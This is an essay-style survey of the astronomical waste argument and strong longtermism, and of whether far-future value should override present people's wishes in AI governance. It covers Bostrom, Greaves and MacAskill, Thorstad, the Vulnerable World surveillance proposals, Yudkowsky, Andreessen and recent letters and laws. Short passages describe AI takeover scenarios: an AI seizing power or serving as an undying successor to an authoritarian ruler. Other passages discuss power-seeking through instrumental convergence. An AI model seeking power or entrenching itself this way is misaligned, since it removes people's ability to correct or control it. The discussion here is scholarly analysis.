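# Astronomical Waste and AI Governance: Whether the Value of the Far Future Should Override What Present People Want

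## What the astronomical waste argument says

The astronomical waste argument is a moral argument about the size of humanity's future. The part of the universe that people could one day reach has room for vastly more people than have ever lived, and its stars will supply energy for billions of years. If those lives would be good, an enormous amount of value depends on whether humanity survives long enough to get there. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the argument and gave it its usual form in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He argued that utilitarians, who judge an act by the total well-being it produces, should put humanity's survival ahead of nearly everything else.

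Advanced artificial intelligence makes this a practical question. It might kill everyone, but it might also supply the medicine and engineering that a long and good future would need. Governments and companies have to decide how fast to build it, what to forbid and who gets a say. Most living people will judge those decisions by what happens to them, their families and their countries. Someone who believes that a slight change in the odds of reaching the far future outweighs anything that could happen to these people may conclude that their wishes should be overridden.

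### The estimate

Bostrom begins with the energy that is literally going to waste as stars shine on empty space. An advanced civilisation could have used this energy, which can't be recovered, to sustain people with lives worth living. Each year of delay in settling the universe therefore has an opportunity cost, in that we forgo the lives the lost energy could have supported.

Bostrom bases his estimate of the loss on the number of stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, which has about 10 trillion (10¹³). Drawing on published speculation about advanced nanotechnology, he supposes that a structure built around each star could use its energy to perform 10⁴² operations a second, or 10⁵⁵ for the whole supercluster. A typical estimate of the human brain's processing power is 10¹⁷ operations a second or less, so that would be enough to run about 10³⁸ simulated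 human minds at once. If each mind lives for roughly a century, a century of delay loses 10³⁸ potential lives. A century has about three billion seconds, so the loss is roughly 10²⁹ lives per second.

That figure assumes that simulated minds would have experiences, which many people doubt, so Bostrom also gives an estimate for biological humans. If 10¹⁰ people, somewhat more than live on Earth today, could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time. Each second of delay would then lose more than 10¹³ (ten trillion) potential lives. This estimate is still enormous, though it is smaller than the first by a factor of about 10¹⁵.

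Bostrom meant these as lower bounds. An earlier calculation by the astronomer Milan Ćirković had put the loss at 10⁴⁶ lives per century or more, but Bostrom declined to rely on it because it assumed that a civilisation could use all of the wasted energy productively, which no known technology comes close to doing. Later estimates vary just as widely. In *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), the philosophers Hilary Greaves and MacAskill set out scenarios in which the total number of future lives ranges from 10¹⁴, if humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, to 10³⁶ for biological people across the Milky Way and 10⁴⁵ for digital ones. Even the Earthbound figure is more than ten thousand times the present population, so the argument still applies if space travel is ruled out, although with much lower stakes.

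### Why safety comes before speed

Bostrom argues that a utilitarian should put reducing existential risk ahead of settling space sooner. Existential risk is the risk of extinction or of another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. He grants that the estimate seems to favor haste, since if one second of delay means ten trillion fewer lives, anyone who brings settlement forward by one second has done more good than any charity in history. But humanity might never settle space at all, and he holds that reducing existential risk by a single percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

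The paper gives that result with only a remark that galaxies last for billions of years, but the working is short. It uses expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, and summed. Suppose that value accrues evenly over a period of T years, and that humanity reaches that period with probability p. The expected value of the future is then proportional to p × T. A delay of d years shortens the period to T − d, since the date at which the stars burn out stays where it is. One percentage point of extra safety makes up for the delay as long as

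(p + 0.01) × (T − d) ≥ p × T,

which means that d can be as large as 0.01 × T / (p + 0.01). No probability exceeds 1, so the tolerable delay is always at least 1 percent of T. Take T to be a billion years, which is cautious for a galaxy, and 1 percent of it is 10 million years. If the odds of survival were only even to begin with, the tolerable delay would be nearly twice as long.

In this calculation, the trade-off between safety and speed is the same whether the supercluster would hold 10²³ people or 10³⁸, because delay and extinction destroy the same kind of value. The size of the population matters when comparing the future with people alive today. On the biological figures, a billion years would hold about 10³⁰ lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by one part in 10²⁰, a change far too small to detect, would then be worth ten billion lives in expectation, more than everyone on Earth.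 Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for the willingness to let a tiny probability of enormous value outweigh a near-certain ordinary good, and much of the resistance to the argument stems from this concern.

The same comparison works in relative terms. EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, an entry on the main discussion site of effective altruism (a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good), suggests that a decade of delay might lose a billionth of all the value that humanity could attain. A 0.1 percent risk of existential catastrophe over that decade loses a thousandth of that value in expectation, which is a million times more. The entry adds that because new technologies are also the source of most existential risk, the effect of faster development on safety will matter far more than the time it saves.

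Toby Ord generalizes this in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. He draws humanity's value at each moment as a curve over time, and the area under it is the value of the whole future. Bringing all progress forward by one year swaps a year at today's level for an extra year at the level humanity will have reached at the end. That gain is the same whether the future lasts a million years or a billion, but better odds of survival multiply the entire area, so their value grows with the length of the future. For a species that lasts a million years, most of them on a high plateau, a one-year advance is about as good as a one-in-a-million improvement in near-term survival, and Ord thinks the improvement in survival is much easier to achieve.

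In Ord's model, the value of faster progress also depends on whether it changes when humanity ends. If humanity ends because the sun burns out, faster progress leaves more time at the highest level humanity reaches. If it ends because of something humanity invents, faster progress may bring that invention forward too, in which case advancing progress by a year only removes a year at the present level. Ord concludes in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* that the standard case for advancing progress cannot stand as it is, because we know too little about which of these is true.

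The figure of 10 million years also assumes that if humanity survives the present danger, it will last for something like a billion years. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad considers what happens if the danger never goes away. If the risk of extinction is r in every century, the expected future is worth (1 − r)/r centuries like this one, or four centuries at a risk of 20 percent. Cutting this century's risk from 20 percent to 19 would then be worth a twentieth of a century, or five years, because a later catastrophe would probably destroy whatever the effort had saved. For the value to reach millions of years, there must be what Thorstad calls a time of perils, a stretch of high risk followed by very low risk. If the later risk is constant, it must be about one in ten million per century to give an expected future of a billion years. Thorstad finds the evidence for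 such a drop weak. Bostrom's argument needs this drop, or something close to it, but his 2003 paper does not discuss it.

Strictly, astronomical waste means the good lives lost for each unit of time that settlement of the reachable universe is delayed. Because delay turned out to be a smaller worry than extinction, later writers usually use the phrase to mean the loss from never expanding, or from expanding badly. *Astronomical waste*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, defines it as the opportunities we lose by not colonising the universe. The EA Forum entry proposes "astronomical stakes" for the broader idea, and that is the better term for the total value that depends on whether humanity reaches a very large and good future.

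### What the arithmetic takes for granted

These numbers have moral force only under some assumptions about value, and Bostrom is open about most of them. He assumes that the value of good lives adds up, so that one more happy person is worth as much in a crowded universe as in an empty one. He also assumes that a life counts the same whenever somebody lives it, and that merely possible people count. The 10²³ inhabitants of the supercluster do not exist, and if humanity dies out they never will, so none of them would suffer from the extinction. Finally, he assumes that their lives would be worth living, which he considers a weak assumption because most people think lives today are.

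He does not think one has to be a utilitarian to accept this much. Someone who values friendship, noble character or beauty above pleasure reaches the same conclusion if those goods add up across people and time. Even if part of what makes a world good is its variety, and variety grows more slowly than population, the conclusion holds as long as some other significant part of the good keeps growing with the number of people.

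Bostrom also says that the argument can tolerate some discounting, which means giving later benefits less weight. At a constant rate, this is true only if the rate is very low. At 1 percent a year, an endless, even stream of value is worth about a hundred times what it yields in one year. If humanity was already more likely than not to survive, raising its chance of survival by one percentage point then justifies a delay of one or two years, far less than 10 million years. So the argument depends heavily on refusing to discount. Ord defends this refusal. He points out that economists have sound reasons to discount money, since people will probably be richer later and get less from each dollar, but that those reasons do not apply to well-being itself. He also cites experimental evidence that people who choose on behalf of their children or future generations hardly care when a benefit arrives.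 That evidence supports one of the argument's assumptions, that timing does not matter, but it leaves open whether the same people would count someone who may never be born.

### People who exist and people who might

On what philosophers call an impersonal view, the lives of possible future people count, including people who will exist only if we make certain choices. On a person-affecting view, whether an act is better or worse depends only on how it affects people who already exist or will exist whatever we choose. Extinction would be terrible on both views. On an impersonal view, nearly all of the loss is the future lives that nobody gets to live, while on a person-affecting view, the loss is what happens to the people who die.

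"Astronomical Waste" (2003) also considers the person-affecting view, first assuming that nobody now alive will survive to benefit from space colonization. Sudden extinction would then take an average of 40 years from each of the six billion people alive when Bostrom was writing, or 240 billion years of life in total. He considers this loss comparable in scale to world poverty, hunger and disease. On this assumption, a person-affecting utilitarian should still take existential risk very seriously, but it no longer outweighs every other cause, and where she can do the most good will depend on her skills and position.

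Bostrom thinks that, on a person-affecting view, the interests of future generations mostly cannot reverse this conclusion. Any act with large effects on the future also changes who meets whom and which sperm fertilises which egg, so different people come to exist. The act therefore makes hardly any particular future person better or worse off, and a person-affecting view gives us no general moral reason to choose one set of possible people over another.

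Some people alive today might live to see the settlement of space if researchers find a way to stop ageing, and Bostrom thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of this below 1 percent. These people could have billions of years of experience with much greater mental powers. If additional years do not lose their value, even a 1 percent chance of such a life is worth an astronomical amount to the individual. Speed then matters again, because the technology has to arrive before the people who would benefit from it die. A total utilitarian, who counts possible people too, should still always choose safety when it conflicts with speed, but a person-affecting utilitarian has to weigh the risk that people die of old age against the risk that everyone dies in a catastrophe. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) weighs these risks for AI, considering only existing people.

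So two people can accept the same figures about stars and brains, and the same estimate of how dangerous AI is, and still disagree about how fast to build it. If the reason is that only one of them thinks possible people count morally, more research into the risks would not resolve the disagreement.

### Better, obligatory, imposable

The argument has since become part of longtermism, the view that making the distant future go better is one of the most important moral tasks people face today. Greaves and MacAskill defend strong longtermism, the stronger view that effects on the far future (roughly everything more than a century away) matter most in today's most important decisions. They state this view in two versions, an axiological one about which options have the most value and a deontic one about what we ought to do. People who argue about AI often fail to distinguish the two, and add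 a claim about power that neither version includes.

Suppose that a ten-year halt to the most advanced AI work would lower existential risk by one percentage point. Someone could make three different claims about the halt. The first is that the world with the halt is better, in the sense that it has higher expected value. The second is that people ought to bring the halt about, for instance by voting for it or by refusing to work on the technology. The third is that a government may force the halt on everybody, including a woman with a fatal illness who hopes that AI will find the cure in time and who sees no reason to give up her life for people who may never exist. A company that races ahead because it expects a magnificent future also uses force, in that it imposes a risk of death on billions of people who did not agree to it.

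A utilitarian can move trivially from "better" to "ought", because utilitarians think we ought to do whatever has the best expected results. But most of us believe that one may not do certain things to a person even for a good end, and that nobody has to sacrifice everything whenever a sacrifice would do more good. Greaves and MacAskill argue that the far future is valuable enough for the deontic version to hold on any plausible moral theory. Andreas Mogensen's *Staking Our Future* rejects one principle that would support this conclusion, that such limits become insignificant once enough is at stake and we ought simply to do whatever is best. Ord's curves show how much value an act puts at stake, and he says that they don't cover personal freedoms or unbreakable rules.

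Even when people ought to do something, forcing them to do it needs a different kind of justification. I may be certain that my neighbour ought to give a tenth of her income to the poor, and she may even agree, but it does not follow that I may take the money from her. A government may tax her, but people usually defend its right to do so by pointing to elections, laws and courts, or to what citizens owe one another, not merely by saying that the money will do more good elsewhere. A thoroughgoing utilitarian will reply that we should judge coercion, like any other act, by its results, including the resentment and abuse it tends to bring. That reply is consistent, but it appeals to a standard that the people being coerced reject, and they were objecting to being ruled by it.

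When governments and companies make decisions about advanced AI on behalf of people who disagree, the dispute is over whether anyone may impose the choice. The 2003 paper takes no position on this. Bostrom argues that a future in which humanity survives and expands is astronomically better, and that utilitarians should therefore make reducing existential risk their chief goal. He allows that mixed views, which combine utilitarian considerations with others, might or might not lead to the same conclusion. He compares this goal with other philanthropic causes, to which people give their own money and time. The paper does not mention governments, laws or votes, and it does not argue that a utilitarian who has worked out what is best may make everyone else go along with it. Anyone who cites it as a reason to overrule the public has added a premise about authority, which needs a separate argument.

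## Where far-future value has been used as a reason in AI strategy

Many people who want governments to restrict AI, or to leave it alone, also believe that the future could hold trillions of lives, but that belief may not be the reason for their advice. Mentioning existential risk doesn't show that it is, because extinction would also kill everyone now alive. One way to check is to leave out everyone not yet born and see whether the argument still supports the recommendation. If it does, the far future may strengthen the argument but isn't essential to it.

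Greaves and MacAskill argue that donors can do far more good by funding AI safety than by giving to the best charities for people alive today, because so many future lives are at stake. The cost of following this advice falls mostly on people who choose to give. Laws, bans and surveillance also burden people who never agreed to them, so the reasons their supporters give matter more.

### Bostrom on surveillance and global governance

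Bostrom's 2003 paper did not discuss governments, but *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) discusses them at length. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided one through luck rather than care. His main illustration is an imagined history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Scientists could not keep the discovery secret for long, and police could not confiscate all the glass. Most people would never use the bomb, but the few who did would destroy many cities.

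Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has left the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He lists artificial intelligence among the technologies that might one day give states a strong incentive to use them destructively.

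Bostrom argues that policing and global governance, if both were strong enough, could protect against most such technologies. Police would need to be able to stop almost any individual before they act. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. AI software watches the feeds and passes anything suspicious to human officers, who can question the wearer or send a response unit. He estimates that if the system cost about $140 per person a year, it would take less than 1 percent of world GDP. Global governance would need the power to compel states. A country that refused to monitor its citizens because it valued their privacy would be, in Bostrom's words, "a delinquent member of the international community". The hypothesis is compatible with a single dominant superpower holding the power to compel.

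These measures would take away much of living people's privacy and expose them to tyranny. Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and that a world government, once captured by a bad ideology, might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He argues only that there is a pro tanto reason for the measures, one that other reasons can outweigh, and he doesn't say whether they are justified on balance. He limits the case for surveillance to suppressing acts that a very large supermajority strongly condemns. He also suggests starting with narrower steps, such as background checks for staff in certain laboratories.

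Bostrom's argument about timing makes his proposal less conditional than it sounds. A surveillance system takes years to build, and a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to respond, so the system may have to exist before anyone has seen the threat. A government could build it and leave it mostly switched off. Bostrom admits this amounts to "turnkey totalitarianism", but says some added risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting. People would then face that added risk even if nobody ever made such a discovery.

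The case for these measures does not depend on the value of future people. Bostrom mentions a version of the hypothesis about existential catastrophe but uses a lower threshold, which he calls devastation. He defines this as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts more than a decade. He wanted to know when the danger would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures, and he thinks losses well short of extinction would be enough. He expects that if a few great cities were destroyed, there would probably be strong public support for locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

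Probability plays a more ordinary role here than in the astronomical waste argument, since Bostrom says the case for surveillance is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is likely. If only living people count, someone who gives the hypothesis a one-in-a-billion chance has almost no reason to accept the freedom tag, because the expected loss is about one life. Including the supercluster's 10³⁰ potential lives would raise the expected loss to 10²¹ lives, but Bostrom does not argue this way. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, existential risk researchers who have criticised surveillance proposals, therefore could not defeat his case for surveillance merely by denying that possible people count.

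Bostrom does appeal to the long-term future elsewhere in the paper, as a reason against caution. He rejects a general halt to technology partly because nobody could enforce one, and partly because it would itself be an existential catastrophe, which he calls permanent stagnation. People alive today would lose a good deal from such a halt, but only the loss of everything humanity might have become could put it in the same class as extinction. He prefers to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones.

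### Musk and the 2003 paper

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and owns an AI company, has publicly promoted "Astronomical Waste". The newspaper Deccan Herald reports that he reposted a link to it in 2022 with the line "Likely the most important paper ever written." Salon (2022) dates the repost to 24 May and attributes the line to the tweet Musk was sharing, so the words were someone else's. In his own words, he called MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), a popular case for longtermism, "a close match to my philosophy".

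Musk appeals to the distant future most plainly when he talks about rockets. He has argued that humanity must settle other planets because the expanding sun will eventually incinerate the Earth, though he allows that this is several hundred million years away. In a 2017 email about his pay at Tesla, which came to light when shareholders sued over the projected $55.8 billion package, he wrote that he wanted the money to reduce existential risk by putting it toward Mars. He thus gave a long-term goal as his reason for a transfer at other people's expense, but the plan has little to do with AI.

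When Musk talks about AI, his reasons depend less on the far future. In 2023 he said that AI far smarter than any human might be the most pressing existential risk. He later told Senator Ted Cruz that there was a 20 percent chance of robots annihilating humanity and an 80 percent chance of extreme prosperity for all. Both outcomes would matter even to someone who cares only about her own family.

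Deccan Herald suggests that a longtermist outlook explains Musk's part in dismantling American aid to the world's poor in 2025. This is the newspaper's interpretation, and Musk himself spoke of waste and fraud. MacAskill told the newspaper that longtermism does not mean ignoring present suffering, and that protecting the future requires international cooperation and the institutions that support it. Bostrom said that Musk didn't seem to follow any one school of thought. The newspaper also describes Bostrom's calculations as a call to colonise space, but omits his conclusion that safety comes before speed.

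### Arguments from the deaths of people now alive

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has proposed some of the most drastic restrictions on AI. In an article for *TIME* in March 2023, he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armed forces. He wanted states to be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the ban, and to run some risk of nuclear war to enforce it. His reason was that if anyone built a superhuman AI under anything like present conditions, it would most likely kill everyone on Earth. He wrote about a girl who had just lost her first tooth and might not get the chance to grow up, and his argument did not depend on the value of future generations.

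*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gives the same reason in its title. They want an international treaty that would outlaw research into more powerful AI methods and have inspectors monitor even small collections of the most advanced chips. The treaty would directly burden scientists and companies, and would deny everyone else any benefits the forbidden systems might have brought.

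Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared a statement by MIRI with a text by an advocate of faster AI and one by critics of AI's present harms. In the passage they quote, MIRI predicts that a misaligned superintelligence would "disempower and wipe out humanity". Oldenburg and Papyshev describe such risks as speculative and long-term. Anyone who believes this forecast, which many people consider speculative, expects the superintelligence to kill everyone alive at the time, and Yudkowsky thinks that today's children could be among them.

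With about eight billion people alive, each percentage point of extinction risk means 80 million expected deaths. Suppose that halting AI would delay new medicines and that a million people would die as a result. Among people alive today, the halt would still save lives on balance if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than one part in 8,000. Someone who thinks it would lower the risk by only one part in a million, which saves 8,000 lives in expectation, can support the halt only by counting future people or for some other reason. Yudkowsky thinks the danger is so high that counting future lives as well would not change his conclusion.

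The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen also argues from present deaths, but to the opposite conclusion. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he claims that AI can save lives and that slowing it down will lead to deaths, and he calls the deaths it would have prevented a form of murder. He wants companies to be free to build, which leaves the public to bear whatever harm unregulated AI does. He would also like the world's population to reach 50 billion and then spread to other planets, and Oldenburg and Papyshev find in his vision a hope of abundance and perhaps of an interstellar society. But he treats this future as an ambition and does not weigh the unborn billions against people who might be harmed on the way. He lists "existential risk" among the enemies of progress.

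Yudkowsky and Andreessen could agree completely about the moral status of possible people and still give opposite advice, because they disagree about what advanced AI will do to people who already exist. Better evidence about the technology could in principle settle that disagreement.

The critics in Oldenburg and Papyshev's comparison work at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). They want society to be able to refuse a harmful system even when engineers know how to build it. They focus on justice for marginalised communities now, and neither fear AI as an existential threat nor celebrate it as a source of growth. They agree with Yudkowsky that people should sometimes decline to build a technology, without accepting his forecast or Bostrom's estimate of future lives.

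### Letters, restrictions and laws since 2025

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on technology risks, published its Statement on Superintelligence. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that could significantly outperform all humans at essentially every mental task. The prohibition would last until there is both broad scientific agreement that developers can proceed safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in". AI Safety Newsletter reported more than 50,000 signatories. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, puts the number at over 133,000.

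A ban of this kind would make living people wait for anything superintelligence could do for them, including cures for diseases they already have. The organisers introduce it by listing concerns that include economic obsolescence, the loss of freedom, dignity and control, national security risks and human extinction. All of these would harm people alive today, and the organisers do not estimate how many people might live later.

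The signatories' demand for public support also fits badly with an argument from astronomical stakes. If the value of the far future outweighs everything else, present opinion matters only insofar as it affects the outcome. Yet the signatories give living people a veto over lifting the ban, and the organisers cite polling in favour of the ban. Rost notes that some researchers go further, holding that nobody may develop superintelligence without the explicit consent of humanity as a whole. That objection concerns the rights of people who can give or refuse consent, which excludes anyone who might live in a million years. According to Rost, Britain's House of Lords debated a moratorium on superintelligence in early 2026.

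In "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from July 2026, employees of AI companies make a much milder request. They ask the United States government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They do not ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder noted in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They warn that AI systems may soon do AI research themselves, and that progress could then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They argue that society may need to gain time, and that no company or country can slow down alone while its competitors keep going.

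The letter asks only for preparation, so it places little immediate burden on living people. The burden could be heavy if a government later used the tools, and some signatories said so. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a list of signatories copied from the letter's site on 28 July, with comments from 70 of them. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines warned that many proposals for a slowdown would put control of AI into a few hands, but he signed because he thought a mechanism invented during a crisis would be worse. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, and he feared a race that no nation would win.

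Klaudia Krawiecka, a security engineer at Meta, was one signatory who did consider future generations. She wrote that we owe them a technology "deployed with intention, not just speed". Most parents would agree, but this is very different from the astronomical waste argument. A duty to leave our successors a decent world does not specify how many successors there should be, or imply that their number outweighs every claim of the living.

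In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi quotes Vie McCoy of OpenAI, a signatory who looked forward to "a thousand beautiful futures" in a galaxy that humans would share with many superintelligences. McCoy supported preparing to slow down but opposed stopping, and promised to fight any permanent pause on behalf of those who want to eliminate death and disease. McCoy's comment treats both the galactic future and sick people's need for cures as reasons against a long halt.

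A joint letter is weak evidence of what its signatories value most. The same blogger praises the drafters for leaving the existential threat vague, because people could then sign without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. He thinks the phrase "address emerging risks" is deliberately ambiguous. Soares objected to this vagueness. As he describes the debate, some experts put the chance that AI destroys civilisation at 2 to 20 percent and others at more than 90 percent, and he remarked that if engineers disagreed like this about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once. He complained that the letter understated the danger to people alive now, and that objection does not depend on the value of future generations. The letter does show which reasons its drafters expected colleagues and officials to accept. Some signatories may well care a great deal about the far future, but they did not ask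 the American government to act on it.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was one of the signatories. In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello to another tree. He says that in four years AI has gone from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, while governments still move at their old speed. Someone could share this worry without valuing the far future.

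The American government had restricted particular models by then. Fortune (2026) reports that export controls made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unavailable for several weeks. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers after officials concluded that its capabilities were similar to those that had led to the restrictions on Anthropic. In Fortune's account, officials were reacting to what the models could already do.

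Legislators have set their thresholds far below extinction. In September 2025 California enacted SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It defines catastrophic risk as starting at the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025 with a similar definition of critical harm, which started at 100 people or a billion dollars. Bostrom's threshold for devastation, at 1.2 billion deaths, is 24 million times California's. The difference makes sense because the thresholds are meant to justify different measures, and requiring developers to publish a safety plan needs much less support than requiring everyone to wear a surveillance camera.

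These definitions also don't distinguish harms above the threshold by scale. An accident that killed 51 people and one that killed everybody would both count as catastrophic. A legislator who wanted far-future value to guide the law would have to treat extinction as a separate category.

### How often the far future carries the argument

| Text | Proposal | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2019 | Develop the capacity for mass surveillance and strong global governance, if other reasons do not outweigh this | A technology might kill 15 percent of the population or halve world GDP for over a decade |
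| Yudkowsky in *TIME*, 2023 | Halt large training runs worldwide, by force if necessary | Superhuman AI would kill everyone |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Monitor advanced chips and ban dangerous research by treaty | Superhuman AI would kill everyone |
| Andreessen, 2023 | Do not slow AI down | Delay costs lives, and growth makes people better off |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and the public supports it | Loss of work, freedom and control, threats to national security, and extinction |
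| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | Develop tools for slowing AI development | Progress might outrun human understanding and control |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Make large developers publish safety plans and report incidents | Incidents that harm more than 50 people or cost over $1 billion |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Make large developers adopt safety plans and report incidents | Incidents that harm 100 or more people or cost at least $1 billion |

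None of the main proposals in these eight texts depends on far-future value. Bostrom and Andreessen each use it as a minor reason for continued development, Bostrom when he rejects a general halt to technology and Andreessen when he hopes for a much larger population.

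## The case for letting far-future value decide

Campaigners and legislators have mostly defended their AI proposals by pointing to dangers to people alive today. Some philosophers go further and argue that the far future matters so much that it should settle the largest decisions we face. The most careful version of this argument is Greaves and MacAskill's 2021 paper, which later became a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). Greaves edited the book with Jacob Barrett and Thorstad, one of the argument's main critics.

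In "The Case for Strong Longtermism", Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill claim that in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the coming century. They mean decisions about how a society or a donor should spend money that could go to any cause, and how a person should choose a career. They judge an option by the results the decision-maker can reasonably expect, given what she knows at the time.

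### How many people to expect

To compare options, Greaves and MacAskill need a single figure for the size of the future. They use the expected number of lives, which is dominated by their largest scenarios. An even chance that humanity is about to die out only halves this number. But suppose we expect 10 billion people per century for a million years. Adding a 1 percent chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years raises the expected number a hundredfold.

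A 0.01 percent chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10³² lives to the expected number of future lives, so Greaves and MacAskill think that no reasonable estimate of that number is below 10²⁴. For readers who distrust such scenarios, they repeat their calculations with two lower figures. The first, 10¹⁸, corresponds to a one-in-a-billion chance of settling the solar system and no chance of anything larger. The second, 10¹⁴, excludes both space settlement and conscious machines.

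### What a society can do about it

The size of the future matters to our choices only if what we do today can change that future. Greaves and MacAskill accept that the effects of most actions eventually become impossible to predict. They therefore look for what they call persistent states, which the world would probably stay in for a very long time once it entered them. Extinction is the clearest example.

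Rule by a superintelligent AI might be another such state. An AI system might seize power itself, or an authoritarian leader might use one to dominate the world and then hand control to an AI successor built to share his ideology. Such a ruler would not age, and it could copy itself and watch every part of society, so it might stay in power for as long as civilisation lasted. If we can still change the odds of ending up in one of these states, our influence could last as long.

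For comparison, they use malaria bed nets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They suppose that there is at least a 0.1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction in the coming century (the expert surveys they cite gave a median of 5 percent), and that a billion dollars, carefully spent, would remove at least 1 percent of that risk. On these figures, a billion dollars lowers existential risk by one part in 100,000, and $100 lowers it by one part in a trillion. They make similar estimates for pandemics and asteroids.

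| Expected lives saved per $100 | If the future holds 10²⁴ lives | If 10¹⁸ | If 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Bed nets (near-term benefit only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the lowest estimate, only AI work beats bed nets. It also has the least evidence behind it, since Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard quantitative evidence on how well AI safety spending works. Someone who dismisses space settlement and digital minds as science fiction therefore has to rely on two informed guesses about AI.

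Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, questions a common reason for expecting an AI catastrophe, which is that advanced AI would seek power because power helps with almost any goal. He replies that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't necessarily rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Similarly, an AI system that cared slightly too much about whether people drink green tea would be misaligned, but it would not necessarily disempower humanity. He finds no good argument that the errors in AI systems' goals will be large enough for that. Still, a gap in the leading arguments does not bring the probability of catastrophe below one in a thousand. On Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, the figure for AI would also remain far higher than the one for bed nets even if it were cut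 by a factor of a billion.

AI also makes Greaves and MacAskill's argument less dependent on the claim that it is bad if possible people never exist. In many AI takeover scenarios, the future contains a vast number of beings whatever we do, but we can affect how well they live. Most person-affecting views can count that as important. The exceptions are views on which we cannot compare two futures at all if different people live in them, and Greaves and MacAskill consider those views implausible.

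### From the best option to a duty

Most people think they may favour themselves, their families and their contemporaries to some extent, even if AI safety is the best use of money. Philosophers call this kind of permission a prerogative. A side-constraint is a prohibition on treating people in certain ways, even for a good end. Greaves and MacAskill use the stakes-sensitivity argument to try to override minor prerogatives without breaking any serious side-constraint.

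They argue from two premises. The first is that we ought to choose a near-best option when the stakes are very high, no serious side-constraint applies and the prerogatives are comparatively minor. The second is that today's most important decisions meet these conditions. So we ought to choose a near-best option in these decisions, and if they are right about value, that option will also be near-best for the far future.

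Common opinion supports the first premise to some degree. Most people reject Kant's view that one should not lie even to save a friend's life, because it ignores how much is at stake. In wartime, people may have to give up luxuries, life with their families and even some of their safety. Preventing an existential catastrophe would matter far more than winning most wars, so Greaves and MacAskill think it plausible that we must at least give up some comfort to prevent one. *In Defense of Stakes-Sensitivity* calls the premise extremely modest.

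The philosopher Karri Heikkinen describes a conflict between strong longtermism and ethical views that refuse to add up benefits across people without limit. On some of these views, preventing any number of mild headaches would not justify letting one person die. Funding AI safety only slightly improves each possible future person's prospects, whereas bed nets save particular children from death. Greaves and MacAskill respond with the case of a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War. He could expect to make hardly any difference to any one person, but he may still have had a duty to fight. They concede that none of their examples involves passing up the chance to save many identified people. A long halt to AI might involve this if it delayed cures for patients who can already be identified.

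Our choices change who will exist, so it is also hard to say whom we wrong by choosing badly. Greaves and MacAskill compare this to climate change. Most of the expected damage will fall on people not yet born, and any climate policy changes who they will be, but governments clearly ought to act. This is a good reply when the question is how well future people will live, for example under an AI ruler. It is weaker for extinction, because climate policy mostly concerns generations that will exist in some form, while extinction would leave no later generation to be worse off.

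### Which constraints survive

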